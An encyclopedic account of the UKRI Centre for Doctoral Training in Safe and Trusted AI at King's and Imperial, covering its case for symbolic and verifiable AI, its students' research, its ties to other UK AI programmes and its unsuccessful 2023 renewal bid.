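# The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI and its place in UK AI safety

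## 2018 to 2021: the Centre's founding and its case for symbolic methods

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI, or the Centre) is a PhD programme that King's College London runs with Imperial College London. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that distributes most public research funding in the UK, awarded it a grant after a competition in 2018, and the first students started in 2019. They study how to build AI systems whose behaviour people can check and whose decisions they can understand.

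The Centre's founders favoured symbolic AI, which they claimed was well suited to making AI safe. Symbolic AI represents knowledge explicitly, for example as logical rules, and reasons over it. Data-driven AI, which includes neural networks and chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learns patterns from data.

### How the Centre began

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a publicly funded programme that trains PhD students in yearly cohorts around one theme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, ran the 2018 competition for centres across its subjects. In its call document, EPSRC (2018) asked each centre for at least 50 students over five intakes, a four-year doctorate and a pool of 20 to 40 supervisors. Students would take assessed courses as well as write a thesis, and would learn from one another throughout the four years.

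The competition had a separate strand for AI, with much the same conditions. UKRI (2018) invited bids for around 15 centres, citing a review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti on how to grow the British AI industry. UKRI wanted the centres to supply skills, so the emphasis on safety seems to have come more from King's and Imperial than from the funder. However, UKRI would reject any bid that did not include teaching in responsible innovation, meaning attention to the social effects of research.

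By June 2018, 37 AI bids had reached the final stage, according to EPSRC's *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* slides (2018). Each winner would receive an eight-and-a-half-year grant. UKRI would pay the studentship costs of at most 40 students, and other sources had to cover at least a fifth of all studentship costs.

King's won one of 16 centres, which shared £100 million according to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*. That averages £6.25 million each, though individual awards may have differed a good deal. The Centre's grant number, EP/S023356/1, appears with its students' papers in STAI CDT's *Publications*.

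King's College London publicly announced the Centre on 21 February 2019, in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*. The plan was for five yearly cohorts totalling around 65 students, or about 13 a year. The number of advertised places stayed close to that. Toni (2020), in *At least 12 PhD studentships available*, promised at least 12 places a year, and Meroño Peñuela (2022) advertised 12 for October 2023, the fifth intake.

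Michael Luck, a dean at King's, was the founding director, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial was his deputy. STAI CDT's *People* also names four founding co-directors: Natalia Criado, Daniele Magazzeni, Fariba Sadri and Francesca Toni. Elizabeth Black of King's had joined as a co-director by October 2020 and later became director.

### What the Centre means by "safe" and "trusted"

In the 2019 announcement, King's counted a system as safe if its makers could give some assurance about its behaviour. People could trust it if they could have confidence in its decisions and the reasons for them. The wording that lasted appears in an undated King's College London leaflet, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, which refers to assurance about "the correctness of its behaviour" and confidence among users, specifically "the average user".

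Correctness is narrower than the everyday meaning of safety. A system behaves correctly when it does what someone specified, so a careless specification can make a dangerous system count as safe. "Some assurance" also doesn't specify how much assurance is needed, so a mathematical proof would qualify and a decent set of tests might too. Black defines safety more strictly in an essay on trustworthy AI, as "formal, technical guarantees" that a system will behave as intended and will not violate its safety constraints (*Reimagining AI Futures*).

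Under the 2019 definition of trust, a system could count as trusted because people were confident in it, even if it did not deserve their confidence. The Centre later required systems to merit that confidence by asking for "well-placed confidence" and replacing "trusted" with "trustworthy". Both changes appear in a recruitment notice that Meroño Peñuela (2022) sent out in May of that year, and "well-placed confidence" remains in STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*.

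Over the same years the Centre switched, inconsistently, from the term "model-based AI" to "symbolic AI". Toni already wrote "symbolic" in October 2020, but Meroño Peñuela (2021) still wrote "model-based" thirteen months later, and the list of courses in STAI CDT's *PhD programme* keeps the older term. Only the label seems to have changed, since the Centre described the techniques in nearly identical words before and after the switch, as an explicit language for representing, analysing and reasoning about systems. The newer label is probably clearer to outsiders, because many of them would also call a neural network a model.

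### The argument for explicit models

The Centre argued for symbolic methods because a symbolic system stores knowledge as statements that a person can read and draws conclusions from them by known steps. An engineer can therefore inspect the system before it runs and afterwards explain a decision by listing the facts and rules that produced it. King's College London added that planning software can build a solution that is "correct by construction", meaning that the method of building it rules out certain errors.

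Explicit statements also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated specification. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of methods for certifying neural networks, describes an automated version in which engineers encode the model and run a verification algorithm on it. The technique is well established for ordinary software, and the survey lists uses in security protocols, hardware and distributed computing.

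An invented example shows what such a proof gives. A delivery robot in an office building follows one rule:

- The robot enters a room if and only if the room is assigned to it and the door is open.

The building's manager adds a constraint:

- The robot never enters an occupied room.

Three facts about a room matter here (whether it is assigned, open and occupied). Each is true or false, so there are eight possible cases, and a program can check them all. It finds one case that breaks the constraint, in which the rule sends the robot into a room that is assigned, open and occupied. The engineer can see from this counterexample exactly what is wrong.

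The repaired rule has one more condition:

- The robot enters a room if and only if the room is assigned, open and not occupied.

If the robot entered an occupied room, that room would also have to be unoccupied, because under the rule the robot enters only unoccupied rooms. This is a contradiction, so the robot never enters an occupied room. The proof covers every room in every building, including those nobody has tested.

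But the robot can only detect whether a room is occupied through a camera and software. Suppose the software misses 2% of occupied rooms. Over 500 visits to rooms that are assigned, open and occupied, the expected number of violations is 500 × 0.02 = 10. If the misses are independent, the chance of no violations in all 500 visits is about 1 in 24,000.

The proof still holds for the rule, but for the physical robot it shows only that the robot never enters a room its camera classifies as occupied. The robot can still violate the manager's constraint when the camera is wrong, and reasoning about the rule can't reduce the camera's error rate.

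The software behind a camera like this is now almost always a neural network, which is much harder to check. What the network has learned is stored in a mass of numerical weights, with no line among them that means "this room is occupied". Imperial College London's *Neural Network Verification in Search of the Missing Spec* also points out that verification needs a specification to check against, which nobody has for many networks. Although the manager can specify when the robot may enter a room, nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a person.

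Black describes data-driven systems as usually "black-box", meaning that people cannot tell how they reach a decision or verify what they do, and as prone to reproducing the biases in their data. She says symbolic systems make explanations and guarantees easier, but she argues for hybrid AI, which combines the two approaches so that systems work at scale and people can still verify them. She adds that hybrids might need less training on large datasets and so less energy.

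The robot is already a simple hybrid, with a learned camera and a written rule, and it shows the problem Black's proposal has to overcome. The rule can be inspected and the proof about it is sound, but the guarantee for the whole robot is only as reliable as the camera. A hybrid is "safe" in the Centre's sense only if someone can also justify firm claims about the learned part, or design the system so that errors in that part do little harm.

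### Testing the claim on one symbolic method

Nandi Schoots, one of the Centre's first students in the 2019 cohort, tested the founding claim in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, which she wrote with Gavin Leech and Joar Skalse and presented at a workshop on AI safety in February 2021. In its notice of the paper, STAI CDT remarked that people often consider symbolic approaches safer than neural ones. Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2021) asked whether that was true of inductive logic programming.

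Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that produces logical rules. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes the aim as finding a set of rules that generalises the training examples. The user also supplies background knowledge. In the invented office, an engineer might list some rooms the robot should have entered and some it should not have, together with the facts about each, and an ILP system could return the repaired rule. ILP is a fair choice for the comparison because it learns from data, as a neural network does, but produces rules a person can read.

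Leech, Schoots and Skalse counted a system as safe when its goals are correctly specified, it acts on them robustly, and people have assurance of both. The Centre's own definition requires only the assurance. They compared ILP with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on six properties. They based this analysis on existing work and ran no experiments of their own.

ILP compared well with deep learning on specification. If the user can write a requirement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), they can add it directly to the background knowledge, and the learned rules must be consistent with it. Deep learning usually penalises violations during training, which discourages them without ruling them out. However, ILP systems built to tolerate noisy data may encourage but not enforce a requirement given through examples, and probabilistic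 ones can violate even the background knowledge. Some requirements, including human values, are hard to express in logic at all.

The result on robustness was mixed. Renaming the terms in the data or duplicating an example does not change an ILP system's output, but flipping a single example from "yes" to "no" can change it completely. Neural networks tend to show the opposite pattern, tolerating most small changes to their input but failing on changes that an attacker has designed.

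Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learner uses to get from a finite number of examples to a general rule. ILP users can control it closely by capping the length of a program or dictating which terms it may use and in what pattern. Deep learning users could control the network's architecture, but researchers poorly understood why training settles on one solution out of the many that fit the data. The drawback of close control, according to the paper, is that a user who constrains the search tightly enough has more or less written the answer by hand.

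Verification is the property closest to the Centre's argument. Neither side has a theoretical advantage, because checking whether a model meets a specification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is fast on every large case. ILP does have the advantage in practice. One can check a property of a learned program by adding the property's negation and looking for a contradiction, as in the proof about the robot, and this is easy for many programs. Leech, Schoots and Skalse reported that exact methods could handle neural networks with thousands of nodes, and approximate methods could handle about 100,000.

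A logic program is also easier to understand, and it is easy to edit because an engineer can add or delete a clause without retraining the system. The evidence cited for its being easier to understand includes a study of 16 people, who could apply a concept they had not worked out for themselves once they could read the program that ILP had learned. More complex programs helped them less. With so few participants, the study shows little more than that such an effect is possible.

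ILP also had three limits. It works where data are already in neat symbolic form, which most real-world data are not. Its performance lagged far behind deep learning on almost every task, including some in chemistry and protein structure where it had once done well. The hybrids then available tended to lose the properties that made ILP attractive, which is a problem for Black's case. The authors acknowledged that ILP had received little effort, counting about 130 ILP researchers worldwide, compared with some 420 researchers at a single deep learning laboratory.

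They suggested a smaller role for ILP. People often cannot state a safety requirement but can point to examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. An ILP system could turn those examples into candidate rules, which people would read, correct and in some cases verify. The finished rules would then serve as the specification for a different, more capable learning system. This would supply part of the missing specification, but only for behaviour that someone can already describe in symbols.

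The counts of researchers and nodes date from early 2021, before ChatGPT, and the performance gap has grown enormously since. Language models now work on text and code without anyone first turning them into logical facts. The Centre's students have followed the field, and their 2026 papers in STAI CDT's *Publications* include one on detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia and another on code that AI agents submit to software projects.

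The same list still includes work on symbolic learning. Amblard and colleagues used it in 2026 to detect failures in a chemical process. In 2025, Ardon and colleagues published a method for learning "reward machines" in first-order logic. A reward machine is a small, explicit description of a task that guides a system learning by trial and error. This approach is similar to the 2021 proposal, which may or may not have influenced it.

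### Proofs about neural networks

From the beginning, the Centre also tried to prove properties of neural networks themselves. An Imperial research group specialising in verification, now called SAIL, announced in March 2019 that it would take part (*Safe & Trusted AI CDT*, 2019). The Centre's first graduate, Patrick Henriksen, wrote his thesis on neural networks and published with Lomuscio throughout his doctorate.

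Without a full specification for a network, researchers usually verify a more modest property called local robustness. They start with an image that the network labels correctly and try to prove that every image within a set distance of it gets the same label. There are far too many such images to test one by one, so a verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all of them together. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case within those bounds, the proof is complete. Otherwise, either a counterexample exists or the bounds are too loose, and the verifier has to search for a counterexample or tighten the bounds.

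Exact verification can take a lot of computation because of the network's building blocks. A common one, the ReLU, passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative input into zero. If a unit's input could fall on either side of zero, an exact verifier may have to treat the two cases separately, and n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Much of the research is about how to avoid checking most of them.

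In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio published Henriksen's first algorithm, which combined a search for counterexamples with a gradual tightening of the bounds. In 2021 they published a better way of choosing which cases to split. In an interview with the Centre, published when he graduated (STAI CDT, 2023), Henriksen said his thesis covers proving that networks withstand disturbances such as noise or shifting light, training them to withstand more, and repairing faults after training. He has since joined Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spin-out.

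In work that SAIL (2023) describes, Henriksen, Francesco Leofante and Lomuscio also tried changing the network to make it easier to verify. They replaced the ReLU with a parametric version, in which training sets the slope for negative inputs. The closer that slope is to the slope for positive inputs, the more accurate a straight-line approximation of the unit is. In their experiments, the resulting networks were "computationally significantly cheaper to verify" (quoted by STAI CDT). This draws partly on the argument for symbolic methods, since the network is built with later inspection in mind.

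Benedikt Brückner, another of Lomuscio's co-authors at the Centre, argues in *Benedikt Brückner* that formal checks are urgently needed because attackers can fool most AI systems with specially made inputs. He adds that existing algorithms often cannot handle large, up-to-date networks. His papers address both problems. In 2023, he, Jianglin Lan and Lomuscio sought tighter bounds, and a 2025 paper extends verification to convolutional perturbations, a class of image changes that includes blurring.

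A proof of this kind could show that the office robot's camera software will still detect the person in a particular photograph if the light dims a little, but not that it will detect a new person in an unfamiliar room. The 2% of missed rooms may well be unfamiliar ones.

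## From 2019: links with other doctoral centres, the Turing Institute and the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

### The other AI doctoral centres

Fourteen universities led the 16 AI doctoral centres of the 2018 round, since University College London and Edinburgh had two each. UKRI contributed £100 million, project partners £78 million and the universities £23 million. UKRI expected the centres to train about 1,000 students over eight years, or roughly 63 per centre, so STAI, which planned for about 65, was about average in size.

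Nine of the 16 centres each applied AI to a single field: four to health and medicine, two to the environment, two to speech and language, and one to music. Imperial led one of the health centres and also helped to run STAI. STAI belonged to a smaller group that studied how AI systems ought to behave, whatever their use. The centres in that group with the most similar subjects to STAI's were at Bristol and Bath.

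Bristol's centre works on interactive AI, meaning systems that depend on a productive exchange with a person. Its leader, Peter Flach, gave voice assistants such as Siri as early examples. In the University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people and machines must interact well if the machines are to be "safe, fair, and intelligible". The centre planned to train at least 50 students, and its 23 partners pledged about £3 million in cash and in-kind support.

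Eamonn O'Neill leads Bath's centre, ART-AI, which works on accountable, responsible and transparent AI. Accountability concerns the people and organisations around a system at least as much as the system itself.

The three remits differ in emphasis, as the office robot from the previous section shows. A STAI student might try to prove that the robot never enters an occupied room. A Bristol student would more naturally study how someone in the room can tell the robot to leave and understand its reply, while a Bath student might study who is accountable for the intrusion. A good thesis at any of the three could cover more than one of these problems.

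The centres' students and staff have met mainly at events. Fifteen STAI students went to a conference for AI doctoral centres in Birmingham in November 2023, according to STAI CDT. On 28 and 29 October 2025, STAI, ART-AI and Exeter's centre on environmental intelligence jointly held a conference in Bath. More than 120 people came, and students showed over 40 posters, according to ART-AI CDT's *The 2025 UKRI Inter AI CDT Conference*.

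ART-AI students ran a session there on AI's effects on jobs and incomes. STAI CDT (2025) reports that its student Matt Barker chaired a session on reaching policymakers, with speakers from Parliament and the government's AI Security Institute. Martim Brandão, a STAI co-director, gave the closing talk and argued that responsible AI should include public participation and challenges to power. His argument is closer to Bath's remit than to STAI's founding definition of safety, so the centres may have grown more alike since 2019.

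STAI shared a funder with the Bath and Bristol centres, but there is no sign that money passed between STAI and either of them, or that they ran a joint research programme. It is also hard to say which centre did best, because UKRI's figures cover what went into the 2018 round, and it does not appear to have published an independent evaluation of the results. The centres' own news pages help establish who did what, but they naturally report successes.

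### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It was founded in 2015 and worked on subjects such as health and environmental sustainability before the government pressed it to do more for defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025).

STAI's students went to the Turing through its enrichment scheme, which gives doctoral students from UK universities a placement of six or nine months in London, usually in their second or third year. The Turing gives them a training fund and an award that depends on where they live, according to King's College London (2024). So some STAI students did receive money from the institute, though probably not much.

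Two students, Anna Gausen and Madeleine Waller, took up places in October 2023. Gausen co-authored *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a report by the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security on risks to safety and security. In STAI CDT's *Q & A with Anna Gausen and Madeleine Waller* (2024), Gausen said her contribution was about how to evaluate AI risk, and that the Turing then kept her on as a research associate for a follow-up project. Waller reviewed a series of workbooks on AI ethics and governance, mainly the one on explainability, and helped make its technical ideas clear to policymakers.

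The Turing accepted three more STAI students, Andrei-Bogdan Balcau, Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli and Chiara Di Bonaventura, for 2024/25. STAI CDT's *Insights from the Turing Enrichment Scheme* (2025) describes what two of them did. Bezou-Vrakatseli joined the ethics and responsible innovation team and helped run a session on public-sector AI at an industry summit. Balcau trained in digital twins, computer models of particular real objects, such as one patient's heart.

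Waller and Bezou-Vrakatseli both worked on explainability, one of the Centre's founding concerns. However, none of the placements was about formal verification, and Gausen's report was about data-driven systems. The placements show that the Turing made use of STAI's students, but not that it adopted STAI's preference for symbolic methods.

The staff link was more formal. Elizabeth Black, STAI's director, and Yali Du, one of its supervisors, became Turing Fellows on 1 March 2024, along with 49 others. In STAI CDT's *Dr Elizabeth Black and Dr Yali Du are appointed Turing Fellows* (2024), Black hoped to help shape national policy on AI skills and called for "a radical shift" in how the country trains AI experts. Black thought they needed to understand AI's social effects as well as the technology. Du researches how to get machines to cooperate and act responsibly when they make decisions. The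 fellowships lasted two years, so they ended in early 2026 unless the Turing extended them.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, demanded that the Turing Institute concentrate on defence, security and "sovereign" AI, which roughly means AI that the UK controls itself. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The institute agreed in August to do more of this work, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure in September. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reported that a "significant" number of projects would close, finish or move elsewhere.

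Defence and national security was only one of three areas in the programme that the Turing launched in October 2025. The other two were environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*). In 2026, an independent review for UKRI found good science but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a stronger focus on defence, through a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core" (UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*).

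The leadership was also changing. The chair, Doug Gurr, resigned on 1 April 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review*, though a recruitment site is not the strongest evidence. UKRI was by then working with an incoming chief executive. The Turing advertised for a chief scientific officer in the summer and a chief technology officer in September. The second advertisement, *Chief Technology Officer*, gives the institute's mission as securing "the UK's national resilience for the age of AI". On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

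It is not clear that any of this cut the Centre's links. The Turing still offers internships to doctoral students at any UK university. Bangor University's *Turing Internship Network* (2026) advertised six in January 2026, in justice, AI safety and the environment. The university told its students that there were four by May, in justice, finance, and defence and national security.

STAI's own news up to the summer of 2026 mentions no enrichment placements after 2024/25. A simpler explanation than the Turing's troubles is that STAI was running out of students at the usual stage for a placement, since the last of its five planned cohorts began in autumn 2023 and finished its third year in 2026. The new priorities might matter more to future students. Work on security like Gausen's would still fit those priorities well, but a student with Waller's interest in ethics and public policy could find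 it harder to get a host.

### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

Autonomous systems are technologies that make decisions with little or no human control, such as driverless cars, drones and some software. In 2020 UKRI put £33 million into a research programme on making them trustworthy. The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) received £12 million of this to coordinate the rest of the programme, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Southampton led the Hub, with Nottingham and King's as partners.

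Separate research projects, known as nodes, each took one theme. The original plan was for seven, including one on responsibility, but UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists only six:

| Node | Leader | University at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
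| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

Imperial, STAI's other university, took part in the £3 million trust node, according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*. The security node published its final report in October 2024.

The verifiability node is the closest to STAI's subject. King's did not lead it at the start, but Mousavi had moved there by 2022, when *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) described the consortium's research. In March of that year Jan Oliver Ringert, a colleague of Mousavi's, advertised a STAI doctoral project on developing symbolic AI together with data and specifications, with Mousavi as first supervisor. The advertisement shows that Mousavi was ready to supervise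 at STAI, but not that a student took the place, because the project had to compete with others for funding.

In *Trustworthiness by design*, Moreau and Mousavi (2024) make an argument that STAI's founders could largely have endorsed. Luc Moreau is also a professor at King's. He and Mousavi complain that many engineers learn "through experience and failure" when they could use mathematical techniques, and that people often specify machine-learning systems by how well they optimise something and say too little about what users need. They want specifications that experts in a field can read and that a tool can check.

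However, Moreau and Mousavi think checking a system before anyone uses it is only a partial solution. A system that learns or works in uncontrolled surroundings also needs checks while it runs. For the office robot, a second sensor could listen for voices and stop the robot at the door if it detected any in a room that the camera had classed as empty. This could catch some of the 2% of rooms that the camera misses, but it would not prove that the robot never enters an occupied room. They also conclude that engineers need help from law, psychology, politics and other fields to decide what the specification should include.

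The University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* says the Hub wanted systems to be "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice by individuals, society and government". Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* says that assurance and certification provide an objective judgement, while users, industry and the public provide a more subjective one.

The objective part is much like the Centre's idea of safety as assurance about correct behaviour. The Hub's idea of trust was broader than STAI's because it covered people who never use a system as well as its users. Suppose the robot's camera were perfect, so that the proof held for the whole machine. The person who sends parcels with it would have good reason for confidence, and the robot could satisfy STAI's definition. It could still fail the Hub's, because the staff might object to a camera that records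 who is at their desk, and a proof about entering rooms doesn't address that objection.

### Responsible AI UK and the harm-auditing project

Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a later UKRI programme, shares some leaders with the TAS Hub. According to RAI UK, Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton is its chief executive and the director of the TAS Hub. Kate Devlin of King's helps to lead RAI UK's work on policy and public engagement.

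Caitlin Bentley, who lectures on AI education at King's, sat on the Hub's skills committee and its working group on equality, diversity and inclusion. She is now a co-director of STAI and a member of RAI UK's delivery team (STAI CDT). She brought STAI and RAI UK together at the Bath conference with a workshop based on an RAI UK study of why disciplines struggle to collaborate. One cause is that technical researchers may value a new method that has no present use, while social scientists want to know how it would affect society.

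STAI's director is also linked to RAI UK through joint research. Black and Elena Simperl, a STAI supervisor, work on Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a project funded by RAI UK. Simone Stumpf of Glasgow leads the project, which runs from March 2024 to March 2028. It has £3.4 million in funding, 25 researchers at seven universities and 23 partner organisations, according to Responsible AI UK's *In conversation with Professor Simone Stumpf* (2024). The funding is not for STAI's doctoral programme.

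The team also includes Alessandro Vinciarelli and Monika Harvey, the director and deputy director of Glasgow's doctoral centre on socially intelligent AI (Digital Humanities Institute's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies*). Leaders of two centres from the 2018 round are therefore doing research together, though through RAI UK rather than the doctoral programme.

An audit here means a systematic check for harms such as errors, bias and unfairness. Experts usually do this, and the project wants to equip people with no background in AI to do it too. One case is SPARRA, a system that predicts a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. It does this every month for about 80% of people in Scotland. Experts have already found bias in it, and the project plans to involve health workers, NHS decision-makers and patients in auditing it. Another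 case is the use of generative AI to write Wikipedia articles in languages with few editors, according to Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM*.

People often disagree about what is fair. Auditing of this kind starts from that disagreement, which formal verification tends to leave to someone else. A hospital might want SPARRA to be equally accurate for every ethnic group, while patients might care more that it is no more likely to miss urgent cases in one group than in another. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. The project's researchers also warn of "fairwashing", in which a company picks whichever measure makes its system look good.

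The team has since released a free auditing tool and is working towards a certification framework, according to the University of Sheffield's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy*. An audit with the tool could reveal harms that nobody had thought to write into a specification, but it can't guarantee that no others remain, because auditors examine only some cases.

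## 2023 to 2026: the unsuccessful funding bid and the successor programme

STAI's grant paid for five yearly intakes, the last due in autumn 2023. The Centre's leaders needed new money to keep recruiting at that scale. UKRI was running a second competition for AI doctoral centres, with up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres and a first intake in the 2024/25 academic year.

### The 2023 competition

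The new centres were to be much like those of 2018 in size and length. UKRI wanted each one to work in at least one of seven priority areas. Six were applications of AI, in fields such as health, defence and the creative industries. The seventh, responsible and trustworthy AI, was the obvious area for a bid from King's. UKRI wanted students in that area to learn about fairness, bias and ethics as well as the technology. It directed bids on the mathematical foundations of AI, with no clear application, to a separate EPSRC competition.

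Panels met in April 2023, and UKRI invited 32 of the outline bids to the full stage (UKRI, 2023). One bid, EP/Y009134/1, was for a centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). Elizabeth Black led it with five colleagues from King's and three from Imperial. The team included Martim Brandão, Caitlin Bentley and Albert Meroño Peñuela, but none of STAI's six founding directors and co-directors.

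At the end of October, on the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UKRI announced 12 winners, and STaR-AI was not among them. The winners shared the full £117 million, an average of £9.75 million each.

### The argument for STaR-AI

Black and her colleagues defined safety almost exactly as STAI had, as having "some assurances" about a system's behaviour. They expanded the definition of trust to require well-placed confidence that a system's decisions "uphold societal values" as well as being appropriate. They also added responsibility, which they defined as anticipating and controlling a system's effects with advice from people of different backgrounds.

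They repeated the founding claim that symbolic AI is "particularly well-suited to ensuring safety and trust", and argued that it also gives people and machines a shared vocabulary. For instance, the manager of the office robot could tell it that a room is occupied, because the robot's rule already uses the term "occupied". A neural network has no such term for the manager to use.

The rest of the argument was about skills. Data-driven AI was surging in popularity, so Black's team thought it crucial for the UK to train people in symbolic methods too. This is a reasonable case for public money, since companies have more reason to train people in popular methods than to preserve expertise in others. But it works only if symbolic skills are useful as well as scarce. The poor performance that Leech, Schoots and Skalse reported for inductive logic programming may be one reason few people learn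 it. Black's team gave no estimate, in the summary UKRI published, of how many symbolic researchers the country had or needed.

The plan reduced the risk of training people in methods that nobody would use, because every student would learn both symbolic and data-driven AI and how to combine them. They would also study social science, law and philosophy. STAI normally expected a first-class degree in computer science or a related subject, whereas STaR-AI would offer personal training plans to people without a computing background.

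The King's summary doesn't mention language models, although ChatGPT had been public for months when the panels met. A team at Edinburgh won with a bid centred on language technology that mentioned ChatGPT near the start. Language models were the hardest case for Black's argument because they were far larger than the networks anyone could formally verify.

### York's alternative: assurance over a system's life

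The successful bid closest to STaR-AI in subject came from Ibrahim Habli and ten colleagues at the University of York. Their centre, SAINTS, was to train 60 researchers in the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems that use AI. They started from the fact that these systems keep changing once in use. Developers retrain the software, or it goes on learning by itself. Users change their habits as they get used to it, and organisations may give it more freedom, as when a car that needed a human supervisor becomes fully autonomous.

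Habli's team gave the example of a cancer screening service that would have to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge. Each adaptation could put patients at risk or make the service worse for one ethnic or income group, so a check before launch can't establish whether the service will still be safe three years later.

Safety engineers often deal with this by maintaining a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for the office robot might claim that it is safe enough to work on one floor during office hours. The proof about the robot's rule would support part of that claim. Engineers would also need tests showing that the camera misses no more than 2% of occupied rooms, and evidence that the robot is too light and slow to hurt anyone it surprises. They would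 also record their assumptions, such as the lighting used in the tests.

Suppose the company then fits tinted glass partitions, and the camera starts to miss 6% of occupied rooms. Over 500 visits to assigned, open and occupied rooms, the expected number of violations rises from 10 to 30. The proof is still valid because the rule has not changed, but the safety case is out of date because it relies on a test result that no longer holds.

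Suppose a member of staff tries to detect this change by checking how the robot classified 100 occupied rooms each month. If the misses are independent and the rate is still 2%, the check will find six or more misses in only about one month in 65, so six misses would be a good reason to withdraw the robot and retest the camera. But even at the new rate of 6%, a monthly check has only about a 56% chance of finding six or more. The company could easily run the less safe robot for a month or two before anyone noticed.

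A safety case can therefore cover risks that a proof leaves out, but its conclusion is weaker because it depends on samples and on somebody's judgement of what is safe enough. A proof can also be part of the evidence in a safety case. STAI CDT describes solutions based on explicit models as ones that "can be guaranteed as safe and correct". For a system in use, someone would also have to keep checking that the model still matched the system. Similarly, if the robot's maker retrains the neural network in its camera software, a proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one.

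SAINTS opened applications for its first cohort in December 2023. The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) called it the UK's "first and only" multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety. This claim depends heavily on the word "solely", since STAI had been training students in safety since 2019, alongside trust and some ethics. The centre's name has since become simpler, as the title of the University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* shows, but it still works on lifelong assurance.

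### How much to read into the decision

UKRI announced the winners without explaining why it had turned down the other 20 bids, so it is not known why it rejected STaR-AI, or whether it preferred York's idea of safety to the one at King's.

The decision is weak evidence of how well STAI had done. UKRI welcomed bids to renew existing centres but set no expectation about how many it would support, and it said it would not give peer reviewers information about the existing centres. Universities that already had a centre had mixed results. Peter Flach of Bristol, who led the centre on interactive AI, won with a bid on "practice-oriented" AI, and Imperial won with one on digital healthcare. Swansea and Exeter reached the full stage but lost.

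There is also no good evidence that the bid failed because it emphasised symbolic methods. That emphasis was clear at the outline stage, which the bid passed. Lincoln's successful bid on farming and food also included neuro-symbolic modelling, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, to make AI's decisions understandable. This was a small part of Lincoln's plan, so it shows only that a bid could include symbolic methods and win. UKRI might still have been reluctant to fund a centre built around them.

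Bids on safety and trust did well. Six of the 32 bids had "safe", "safety", "dependable", "trustworthy" or "responsible" in their titles, and three of those won: York's, Edinburgh's on language technology, and one on dependable robots from Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh. Helen Hastie and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, who each led a node of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, were on the robotics team. Simone Stumpf, who now leads the harm-auditing project that Black works on, seems to have led one of the three losing bids.

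STaR-AI may have had too many good rivals in its own area. At the outline stage, UKRI considered the balance of subjects across bids as well as each bid's quality. If it did so again at the full stage, a strong fourth bid on responsible AI could have lost to a slightly weaker one on another subject. That is a guess, but it fits the results at least as well as a rejection of symbolic AI does.

### The last cohort

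The centre welcomed its fifth cohort, of 20 students, in the same month that the new bid failed (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). The fourth cohort had 14 students (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2022), and Meroño Peñuela had advertised only 12 places for 2023. Some of the extra students may have been funded from other sources.

The 2023 cohort was almost certainly the last that the Centre's own grant paid for. The original plan was for five cohorts, and the terms of recruitment changed immediately after this one. For 2024, the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now* lists at least four "aligned" studentships, whose students would join in the Centre's activities but not be funded directly by it. EPSRC and the telecoms company BT jointly funded one of these. The Centre then advertised a single aligned place, starting in June 2025, to work on auditing AI assistants that write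 articles, as part of the harm-auditing project (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now*).

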